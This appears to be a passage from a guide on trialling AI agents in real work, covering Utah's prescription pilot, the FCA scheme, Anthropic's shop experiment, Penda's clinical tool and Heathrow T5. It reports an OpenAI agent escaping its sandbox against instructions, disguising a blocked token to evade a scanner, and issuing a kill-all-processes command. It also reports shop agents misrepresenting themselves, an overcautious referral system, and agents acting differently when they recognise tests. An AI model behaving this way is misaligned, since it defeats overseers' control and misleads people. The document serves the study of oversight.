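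The trial also includes too few patients to rule out rare harm. If 250 patients each renew one prescription and none suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the rule of three. If all 1,250 patients do so without a serious error, it could still be about 0.24%. Suppose that in the last phase the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions in a month and made ten serious errors. Physicians reviewing a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and those reviewing a 10% sample would miss them all about 35% of the time. The state would then depend on pharmacists and patients to notice the errors.

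### What Utah has found so far

The trial began in January 2026. About three months later, officials wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In analyses it gave to the state, Doctronic rated none of the reported disagreements between the system and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but officials judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

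Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals were right and 31% were overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of cases, either the first physician or a second one considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise this figure. To get a fairer figure, Doctronic would also need second opinions on a sample of the renewals that the first physician approved, just as the finance office's auditor checks invoices on which the agent and the clerk agree.

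The physicians also judged each renewal from information the system had collected. If the system never asked about dizziness, a physician reading its notes might not think of dizziness either. The American College of Physicians also points out that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse, and argues that agreement rates alone do not show the system is safe to use without a physician's prior review.

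Slides from the State of Utah report that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. This comparison is sensible, since nobody should expect an AI system to agree with physicians who disagree among themselves. But the comparison has the same weakness if everyone relies on the same notes. In addition, the physicians who supplied the results work for Doctronic. The state has since started an outside evaluation.

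According to the slides, the state also made other changes during the trial. It removed one drug from the list, tightened requirements for medical records and continuity of care, and clarified in the terms who is liable. These changes are useful results, because a trial that doesn't lead to any changes has probably revealed very little.

The state did a poor job of notifying its own medical board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and according to Fierce Healthcare, the system was already live. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. The invented finance office could avoid a similar dispute by consulting its auditor and its bank before the first live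 payment.

Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the system had been overcautious and that they could adjust it to approve more medicines. This would probably help some patients. But the 91% agreement rate is for the more cautious version, and the extra approvals would come from cases that the system now treats as doubtful. The agreement's protocol provides for regular updates but does not require the patient count to restart after an update. A careful trial would return at least the newly approved kinds of cases to review before issue.

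Utah is also starting to test AI on more kinds of decisions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports three new pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that people outside the state government and the companies will evaluate them. Good results from Doctronic's trial would be little evidence that the acne system is safe, because choosing a first treatment differs from renewing one a physician has already chosen.

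### AI Live Testing in the United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, runs a looser scheme. Under its *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, firms try out AI systems on real customers with advice from the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI.

A firm must already have a working system, have done some testing and intend to launch within months. In the "discovery" phase, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system will do, who oversees it and what could go wrong. In "framework validation", they examine whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. The firm tests the system in the live market only after these two phases, and evaluates the results jointly with the FCA. Each group of firms tests for about six months, depending on how long it takes to gather enough evidence.

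The FCA can suspend a firm's participation at any time. Participation covers one use, and the firm must discuss any material change to that use with the FCA. This gives some protection against scope creep, although the terms do not define "material". The FCA may waive or modify rules for a firm where appropriate. It does not certify the system, so a firm cannot present completion of the scheme as proof of compliance.

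The terms set no common levels of authority, numbers of customers or pass marks. This makes sense for a scheme that covers both credit scores and payments, but each firm has to devise its own steps. Towers (2026) explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA tests the whole system, including human oversight and the controls on inputs and outputs, because the risks depend on how each firm uses the model. Firms therefore have to present a joint system much like the one in the invented finance office.

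In April 2026, the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. The uses being tested include payments by agents. Testing will finish by the end of the year, and the FCA expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, there is little public evidence of whether the scheme prevents harm or merely helps firms to launch.

### The cost of going slowly

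Every week a useful agent spends in a small trial delays its benefits. Towers says the FCA wants to help firms move beyond "perpetual pilots", which never lead to a launch. Such trials also cost money, because the organisation has to run two processes at once.

The finance office can estimate the cost of delay fairly easily. Suppose the agent would save £1,200 of clerks' time a week by preparing all 1,000 invoices. Keeping it at 200 invoices costs £960 a week in lost savings, so ten extra weeks cost £9,600. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden fault that would cost £24,000 before anyone noticed it at full scale. The expected loss is £2,400, so even if the extra weeks were certain to reveal the fault, they would cost four times as much as they saved. If the chance were 50%, the expected loss would be £12,000 and waiting would be worthwhile.

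This calculation treats a delayed saving and a lost payment as equivalent because both are sums of money. That is harder to justify when somebody else bears the loss, since the supplier who cannot pay wages gains nothing from the office's savings. The office should keep its separate limit on severe harm to outsiders even if extending the agent's authority faster would be cheaper on average.

In medicine, waiting can harm patients. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that obstacles to getting prescriptions account for about 30% of the problem. These are the company's national figures, and they do not show how many deaths its system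 would prevent. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every prescription renewal, under an agreement that lasts 12 months unless the state extends it.

After about three months, Utah had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measures for later phases. Putting safety first is understandable, but without early figures on how many patients got medicine they would otherwise have missed, nobody can tell how much patients lose from another month of caution. The finance office should measure the time saved from the first week onward, even if it does not yet base any decisions on the figure.

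Some precautions cause hardly any delay. Setting the payment software to block payments to unknown bank accounts protects the office from the first day, whereas showing that the agent rarely pays the wrong account might take months of cautious trials.

Going slowly can weaken the evidence. At 200 invoices a week, the office needs 15 weeks to collect 3,000. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the office will never finish testing one version. It could pay the provider to keep the old model available, or move sooner to all 1,000 weekly invoices and collect 3,000 in three weeks. The faster trial puts more money at risk each week. If the agent made a severe error on one invoice in 100 and the clerks missed them all, the office would let through about ten a week instead of two. It should choose the faster trial only if its limits and stop control have already worked in practice.

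## What trials of agents in working organisations have found

Several organisations, including a small shop, a network of clinics, a software company and an AI laboratory, have published fuller results than Utah from using AI systems in real work. Not all of them set out to run a trial, and the clinics' system only gives advice, so it is not strictly an agent. But in each case people dealt with the system while doing their jobs, which is when faults in the joint system of people and AI tend to appear.

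### Agents that were too obliging or too persistent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over Slack. Claude could not handle goods or send real emails. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

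The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. It gave employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

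In one two-day failure, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, then claimed to be a person who would wear a blue blazer to deliver orders. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

The agent caused most of these failures, but its tools contributed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and let the agent always see what it had paid for each item. The agent also got customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research both the price and delivery date of a new product before promising either. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

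Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the full price instead of part of it. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. An office that wants one copy of its agent to approve another's payments should therefore test the approving copy by planting errors in the payments it reviews, as it would test a clerk.

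Nobody ran a comparable shop without the changes, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. After months of pressing the agent for discounts, staff had also begun to tire of asking, so even an unimproved agent might have given fewer. Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free.

Even in the second phase, the agents agreed to things they should have refused. They were ready to fix a price months ahead for a large quantity of onions, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law forbids this. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire them as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. A colleague happened to step in both times, but in a shop with fewer people watching, the mistakes might have gone uncorrected.

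OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying after its environment blocked it. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the agent was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public contest it was working on required entries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from the outside world, and submitted an entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and several used it to set new records, so the effect could not be undone.

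In another case, a security scanner blocked the agent from using a token, a code that grants access to a computer system. The agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a person reviewing actions one at a time might have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what had happened. It also trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the agent's whole trajectory and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

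This evidence is weak. OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these incidents, so the replay could not show how well they handle new kinds of failure. Outsiders cannot calculate how often the agent misbehaved because the company did not publish the number of users, tasks or incidents. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A finance office should rate a near miss like this by the harm it could have done.

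### Advice that came too late

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes as they write them. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. It cannot order tests or prescribe drugs.

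Penda's staff audited 100 answers from an earlier version and found none unsafe, but clinicians had to click a button to get advice and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version therefore ran automatically.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's rollout of an AI tool that advises clinicians, between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to see the tool's advice. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. This let Penda compare 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 who did not, at the same clinics and the same time. The paper reports 39,849 visits in all, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

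At first, the alerts seemed to make little difference. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved. Penda reviewed the warnings and found that most were sound, so it looked at how clinicians were using them.

Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool was often slow. It had slowed sharply when many clinicians used it at the same time, which had not happened in testing before the launch. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit and appointed a colleague at each clinic to help. It also sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved warnings and showed how they compared with their peers.

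Unresolved warnings then fell to 20% of visits among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the coaching, but the faster software arrived at about the same time, and the study cannot separate their effects.

Independent physicians rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, when the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. If Penda had stopped the trial after that month, it might have concluded that the tool did little for diagnosis or treatment.

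Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If each of Penda's 400,000 visits a year took 3.4 minutes longer, they would need about 23,000 more hours of clinicians' time. Korom and colleagues found that the extra minutes went mostly to visits with many alerts, where treatment also improved most.

The error figures call for caution for two reasons. The physicians judged only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may have been in the record rather than the care. The physicians also often disagreed, even about whether a visit contained an error.

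The value of a warning also depended on its subject. Visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis or treatment contained more errors than other visits, but there was no such difference for warnings about tests. Coaching clinicians to clear warnings about tests may therefore have taken time for little benefit. The finance office should check whether each type of alert is associated with more errors before it asks clerks to respond to all of them.

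Penda's safety reviewers judged two patient deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was a baby with low oxygen, treated early in the rollout, when the software did not reliably display red warnings. Nobody knows whether the baby's clinician saw them. Any organisation that runs a tool on urgent cases with its alerts hidden from staff should decide beforehand who will see a warning about immediate danger, even if passing it on spoils part of the comparison.

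A second randomised trial measured whether patients got better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved decisions among more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, but did not significantly change their short-term health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore help patients modestly or not at all. With so few failures, even a trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

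### More work than people could check

The clinics had to persuade people to respond to the AI, while a software company's AI tools produced more than people could read. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it.

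He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The tools may not have caused all of the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the keenest were already more productive. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting, and adjusted for changes in co-workers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Other methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance.

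The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Software took over much of the checking, and the share it checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests without human review rose by more than the percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. If the company now produces 310 in the same time, 32% of them is about 99, or nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. But each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with, and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

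Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to He and colleagues, these measures miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

This failure was in the procedure, which set a target for output but none for review. The company could therefore celebrate meeting its output target without noticing what had happened to review. He and his colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human involvement. The finance office could make the same mistake if it judged its trial by the number of invoices processed.

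Other organisations may not see the same fall. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very busy contributors may account for most of it. The analysis could include only AI use that left traces.

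CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, describes a small innovation company inside a larger public organisation in a safety-critical sector. The company was introducing a computer vision tool to help engineers find faults and plan maintenance. The tool was not an agent, but an agent trial could have the same problems. The team had planned the pilot around technical safety. The organisation left each project team to assess how its tool would affect people's work, and had no process for departments to assess this together. The supplier began to steer the project. Engineers could see that they should redesign the work, but felt they lacked the authority. The organisation paused before its procedures caused more trouble.

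After several workshops, the organisation paused its internal innovation processes to look at the combined effects of its pilots. It proposed a new panel on work design and considered involving trade unions earlier. CIPD reports no fault in the tool and gives no figures for its performance. The engineers, the personnel department and a union representative might have raised the same questions in a tabletop exercise before the pilot began.

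### The cases compared

| Case | What the AI could do | Duration | Comparison | Main result | Where the failures lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, first phase | Choose stock, set prices, grant discounts | About a month | None | The shop lost money | Agent; tools that gave it too little information |
| Shop, second phase | The same, with better tools and a manager agent | Several months | The first phase, with different models and tools | Loss-making weeks largely ended | Agent; a manager with the same weaknesses |
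| OpenAI's long-running agent | Run code on its own inside a sandbox | Not published | Replays of earlier incidents | OpenAI paused access, then restored part of it | Agent; sandbox; checks on single actions |
| Penda's clinics | Advise only | 11 weeks, then a second trial of 12 | Clinicians assigned at random | Fewer errors in the notes; no clear effect on patients' health | Slow interface; late notes; unheeded warnings |
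| Software company | Write code for people or software to approve | 28 months, including ten after the target | Each developer before and after, and colleagues | 2.09 times the output; less human review | Procedure |
| Public body | Help engineers find faults and plan maintenance | Not published | None | A pause to redesign the work | Procedure |

In the shop, the agent itself caused most of the trouble; it had wide authority, and customers enjoyed tricking it. In the clinics, the software company and the public body, most of the known failures came from the people, procedures and interfaces around the AI. Six cases are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, especially as they differ so much in what the AI was allowed to do.

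### What earlier tests could have found

Some of these failures could have been found without live work. A few colleagues playing greedy customers for an afternoon could have discovered that the shopkeeper agent gave discounts to anyone who asked. Andon Labs had already tested agents in a simulated vending business, but Anthropic says such simulations "only get you so far". Nobody would have thought to rehearse the onion contract, but a rehearsal could still have tested for the more general fault, which was that the agents made unusual promises without checking whether they were allowed to.

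OpenAI's agent broke out of its sandbox during an evaluation, which exposed the weakness but also let the agent reach the public internet. An earlier test could have given the agent conflicting instructions, a copy of GitHub with no outside connection, and several hours to work. A short test would have been misleading because the agent needed an hour to find a way out, and older models had given up.

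Penda found several faults before launch. In one, acknowledging a red warning caused the software to check the unfinished notes again, which could produce repeated warnings. Clinicians also waited for alerts that never came, until the designers added a green tick to show that the check had finished. Penda could probably have found the slowness too, by testing the software with as many simultaneous requests as its clinicians would send on a busy morning. Watching clinicians before the rollout would have shown that some wrote their notes late.

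Part of the software company's problem was predictable. If engineers double their output and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has twice as much to check. But the company could not calculate whether reviewers would respond by working longer, letting changes wait or approving them without comment.

Other results depended on live work over several months. Clinicians at Penda learned from the tool, and the share of visits with a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. Developers' output roughly doubled only after about nine months of use. The shop's customers got bored with one trick and invented others. Even a realistic rehearsal cannot reproduce such changes in a day or two. Only live work could show whether patients recovered.

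### Who reported the results

Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop, and it chose which episodes to describe. It was frank about the losses, but losses on snacks and metal cubes cost such a company little. It also argued that many of the failures had clear remedies and that AI managers were "plausibly on the horizon", a conclusion that suits its business. The Wall Street Journal reporters provided a useful outside test.

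OpenAI, too, was reporting on its own model, and it did so only after repairing the faults and restoring access. It concluded that the episode supported its policy of releasing models in stages. That may be right, but a company that found the same faults and could not repair them would have been less willing to report them.

OpenAI also funded the first Penda study and took part in the analysis and writing. Its staff and Penda's were among the authors, and it selected the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians were not told which clinicians had the tool, which reduced the risk of bias but did not remove OpenAI's interest in how the result was presented. OpenAI's announcement gives the relative reductions, 16% for diagnostic errors and 13% for treatment errors. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every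 14. Both versions are correct, but the absolute figures make it easier to judge whether an extra three minutes per visit is worthwhile.

Accounts of the second trial also differ in emphasis. The university's headline is about better decisions, and the text below it mentions the lack of a significant effect on patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Her account illustrates how the tool might help, but a single case cannot show how often it does.

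The software company gave He and colleagues its data but had no part in the analysis or writing, which makes their study more independent than the others. However, the company keeps the data private, so other researchers cannot check it. The lead author has since moved to Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. CIPD's main lesson, that human resources staff should be involved early, is welcome to its members. The case study also describes the benefits of workshops that CIPD's research partner ran.

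The software company and the public body both remained anonymous, which makes their accounts harder to check. Anonymity may also be why they let researchers describe problems they would not have put in a press release.

The larger bias comes from unreported trials. Suppose 100 organisations try out an agent and 40 succeed. If half of the successful ones publish their results but only a tenth of the others do, readers will see 20 successes and six failures. They will conclude that 77% of trials succeed, when the true figure is 40%. The same bias would arise whenever organisations publish successes more readily than failures. It can also exaggerate the size of the benefit, because small trials vary by chance and organisations are most tempted to announce the luckiest results.

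Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering a trial before it starts, as they did with the second Penda trial. Anyone can then ask what happened if the trial never produces a paper. Businesses rarely have to register trials of agents. The invented finance office can at least ask its supplier how many customers began a trial, how many finished it, and how many were still using the agent a year later. It should also ask to speak to a customer that stopped using the agent.

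## Why a trial can pass and the launch still fail

A successful trial can mislead the organisation that ran it. The opening of Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow Airport is a well-documented example, because Members of Parliament questioned the people in charge about why the opening was chaotic after months of large trials.

### Heathrow Terminal 5

BAA, which owned the airport, and British Airways (BA), the only airline moving into the new terminal, had both prepared at length. The terminal's publicity team recalls in IPRA's *Highs and Lows at Heathrow Terminal 5* that nearly half a million bags went through the baggage system and 17,000 volunteers tried out the building, with "great results". FlightGlobal reported that BAA told MPs it had run the baggage system fully loaded 20 times. Two weeks before the opening, BAA's strategy director promised that the system would "work perfectly on day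 one".

Heathrow Terminal 5 opened on 27 March 2008. Livingstone and Price (2012), in *Construction Clients Working Meeting*, reproduce a BBC timeline of the day. At 4 am, staff and passengers had trouble finding the car parks. Check-in opened late and queues formed. The first arriving passengers waited an hour for their luggage, a conveyor clogged during the morning, and by 5 pm BA had stopped accepting hold luggage. The first day's problems affected 36,584 passengers, according to UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008). Staff had to sort 23,205 bags by hand, according to the Transport Committee's report, quoted in The Register's *MPs decry Heathrow T5 fiasco*.

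BA planned six months of full testing from September 2007, but building work overran and cut into the preparations. Willie Walsh, BA's chief executive, told the committee that the airline had compromised on the testing and that this was the most important single cause of the opening-day problems (Taylor, *Heathrow Terminal 5 bosses quizzed over opening day chaos*). Staff also had too little time to get to know the terminal. Walsh admitted that they had trained in an unfinished building that differed from the one they entered on the first day (RTÉ, *BA aware of Terminal 5 problems in advance*).

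Colin Matthews, BAA's new chief executive, suggested to the committee that the test bags might have been too uniform, but he had started work there less than two weeks before the opening. His explanation is plausible, because testing with half a million similar suitcases would show little about how a rucksack with loose straps affects a conveyor.

One test result was a clear warning. Travel Weekly's *Heathrow Terminal 5* reports Walsh as saying that the baggage system misplaced five bags in 1,000 during tests, although BAA had designed it to misplace no more than one. The article does not date those tests, so later ones may have gone better.

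Walsh knew of problems before the opening and discussed every week whether to postpone it. Many people had raised concerns, although he pointed out that much of what they worried about worked on the day. BA decided to move in two stages instead of one, but the first stage still included half of its passengers and 54% of its baggage. A smaller first stage would have been awkward because passengers for Paris would not have known which terminal to go to. The only realistic later date was six months away. Travel Weekly's *T5 opening should have been delayed, admits BA boss* reports that Walsh told the committee he regretted not postponing, but also that not going ahead would have cost much more than the chaos did.

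Walsh had an interest in blaming the construction delays, which were BAA's responsibility. The committee blamed both BA and BAA. It criticised BA's training and testing, and was astonished that the two companies had started joint operations meetings only after things went wrong. It accepted that the trials had led to improvements, but concluded that they "failed in the ultimate objective" of making the terminal ready.

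Many of the problems were quick to fix. Livingstone and Price report that punctuality returned to its earlier level three days after the opening, though BA cancelled 300 flights in the first five days, which probably made punctuality easier. If staff could correct so much in a few days, a much smaller opening might have exposed the same faults with far less disruption.

Heathrow's next new terminal, Terminal 2, had fewer volunteers (14,000) and far fewer test bags (100,000). But Airport Technology's *Heathrow T2 Departures* describes how it opened in June 2014 with a single airline, with the others due to join by the end of October. Terminal 2 is smaller, so the comparison is rough. Still, the finance office should not take the size of its trial as evidence that it is ready. Business Travel News Europe's *Spreading wings* reports that Hong Kong and Bangkok also held lengthy trials with thousands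 of people before disastrous opening days.

### How a trial differs from ordinary work

Heathrow's volunteers had no flights to catch, so they weren't in the position of real passengers, and The Independent reported that they got a free lunch and a goody bag. An office can make a similar mistake by testing an agent mainly with people who like it. Suppose two keen clerks in the invented finance office catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, while the other four catch 50%. If the agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 invoices and nobody rejects a good payment, a trial with the two keen clerks would get 98% of invoices right. With all six clerks sharing the work equally, the office would get 96% right. With the two keen clerks on holiday, it would get 95%, which only just meets its pass mark.

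An agent can pass a trial and then fail in ordinary work if the trial has too many easy cases. Suppose the agent and the clerks together get 98% of simple invoices right but only 70% of difficult ones. If difficult invoices make up 10% of the trial, the score is 95.2%. If they make up 30% of ordinary work, the office will get only 89.6% right after the launch, with no change in the agent or the clerks.

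A trial can also pass because of extra support that ends at launch. The agent's supplier may keep an engineer in the office who answers questions in two minutes during the trial, but clerks may have to wait a day for a reply afterwards. Another clinic could not count on the same drop in unresolved warnings that Penda saw in Nairobi without the coaching Penda gave its clinicians.

The newness of an agent can make trial results better or worse. Clerks may check its work with unusual care, but they may also be slow because they don't know the screens. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors planted to test them in the first week, then 75%, 68% and 62% in the next three. The average is 71%, but the rate is still falling, so the office should expect less than 62% after that unless something changes. A short trial may end before anyone notices the decline.

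Deadlines can push managers to relax the pass marks. If the agent scores 93.5% in the trial, a manager who has already announced the launch may argue that this is close enough to 95%. The difference is 15 more wrong invoices a week, or 780 a year. Livingstone and Price note that airports typically fix the opening date before construction reaches its hardest and least predictable phase, and that late building work often reduces the time left for preparations. The same could happen in the office if the connection to the payment system is four weeks late and the launch date doesn't move.

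The office can look for these signs:

| What misleads | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keen testers | The same few people take part in every session | Assign clerks by rota and compare volunteers with the rest |
| Extra support | Helpers answer questions that nobody will answer after the launch | Run the last two weeks with only the ordinary helpdesk |
| Easy cases | Difficult invoices are rarer in the trial than in last year's records | Score each type separately and weight it by how often it normally arrives |
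| Short duration | The trial contains no month-end, holiday or change of staff | Extend it, or keep the agent away from the work it has not covered |
| Novelty | Results are still rising or falling each week | Continue until they settle |
| Relaxed pass marks | Somebody proposes a new mark after seeing the results | Report the result against the old mark and move the launch date if preparation is late |
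| An agent that recognises the test | It takes more care over staged invoices than real ones | Make staged cases realistic and check its conduct on live work |

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if the text it reads shows that a case is artificial. Staged invoices often come from "Test Supplies Ltd", ask for exactly £1,000 and give 12345678 as the account number. The agent might check such an invoice with unusual care or, because no real money is involved, take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Either way, the office would get a wrong idea of how the agent treats real invoices. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may have taught the agent that problems of a certain kind contain a trap.

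The office can test for this in the copy of its payment system. The technician takes 50 old invoices and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has the word "test" in the heading. Because the agent's answers vary from run to run, it processes each version several times, in random order. The technician then compares how often the agent opened the supplier's record, asked for approval and reached the right answer on each version. If the agent opened the record for 98% of the labelled invoices and 80% of the others, a rehearsal with obviously staged invoices would make it look more careful than it is.

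If the agent behaves the same in both versions, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised both as tests. The technician can also search the agent's recorded reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such a remark is useful evidence, but the agent can be influenced by something it does not write down, so a search that finds nothing proves little.

A shadow run reduces the problem because the invoices are real, but the agent may detect that it has no permission to pay. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison after the launch, using the same measures on live invoices. The payment software's block on unknown bank accounts also helps, because it works however the agent behaves.

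### Why known faults remain

A trial can find the right faults and still fail if nobody repairs them. According to Livingstone and Price, staff at Terminal 5 reported many problems that managers never resolved, and the staff eventually lost interest in helping.

Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, measured how often this happens after hospital rehearsals in New Zealand. Each half-day course included three simulated emergencies. A local clinician recorded the latent faults, started the repairs and reported on them three months later. By then the hospitals had resolved 78 of 278 faults, or 28%. The rate depended on the type of fault:

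| Type of fault | Followed up | Resolved after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 46 | 48% |
| Environment, such as the layout of a room | 33 | 42% |
| Organisation | 19 | 32% |
| Tasks | 51 | 27% |
| Staff | 47 | 23% |
| Teamwork | 77 | 12% |
| Other | 5 | 40% |

The hospitals were not significantly more likely to resolve the more serious faults. The researchers scored each fault for severity and likelihood, and the hospitals had resolved 26% of the moderate risks, 30% of the high ones and 32% of the extreme ones, leaving 13 of the 19 extreme risks unresolved. But the hospitals never saw these scores, so the study does not show that staff would ignore them.

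Interviews with 15 of the clinicians suggest that they made the repairs they could make themselves, such as putting up a sign or buying a vest that identified the team leader, but had much more trouble when a repair needed another department. One nurse asked the head of radiology about lead aprons and got no reply. At another hospital, the chief medical officer ran the courses and could take problems directly to the hospital's leadership. The odds of a fault being resolved were about 20% lower for every 100 extra beds a hospital had, though the confidence interval runs from 35% to almost zero.

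The 28% repair rate is uncertain. The researchers got three-month reports for only 20 of 67 courses, and clinicians who had repaired little may have been less willing to report. Of the 885 faults first listed, 607 came from courses with no three-month report. If the hospitals resolved none of those, the true rate would be about 9%. The clinicians also judged their own success, and it is easier to confirm the purchase of a new defibrillator than an improvement in a team's communication. Three months may also be too short for repairs that need money or building work.

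Other hospitals have done better, including the Montreal newborn unit that resolved 76% of its faults before it moved. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) describes seven years of rehearsals in a London children's intensive care unit. The simulation leader and the head of the department made the repairs together, combining knowledge of the faults with the authority to fix them. Of 44 latent faults, 32 did not recur. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fault can recur in a rehearsal only if somebody stages a similar situation again.

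Some of the unit's fixes did not solve the problem. After a simulated severe haemorrhage, the unit wrote a new procedure for obtaining blood. When it repeated the exercise, staff did not know the procedure well and forgot to order some of the blood products. In another rehearsal, staff could not reach the consultants, so the unit bought a mobile phone and stored their numbers in it. The problem came back because the phone did not have the numbers of other essential staff. The unit also changed how it ordered a type of breathing monitor line that had run out, but real shortages still occurred three times afterwards.

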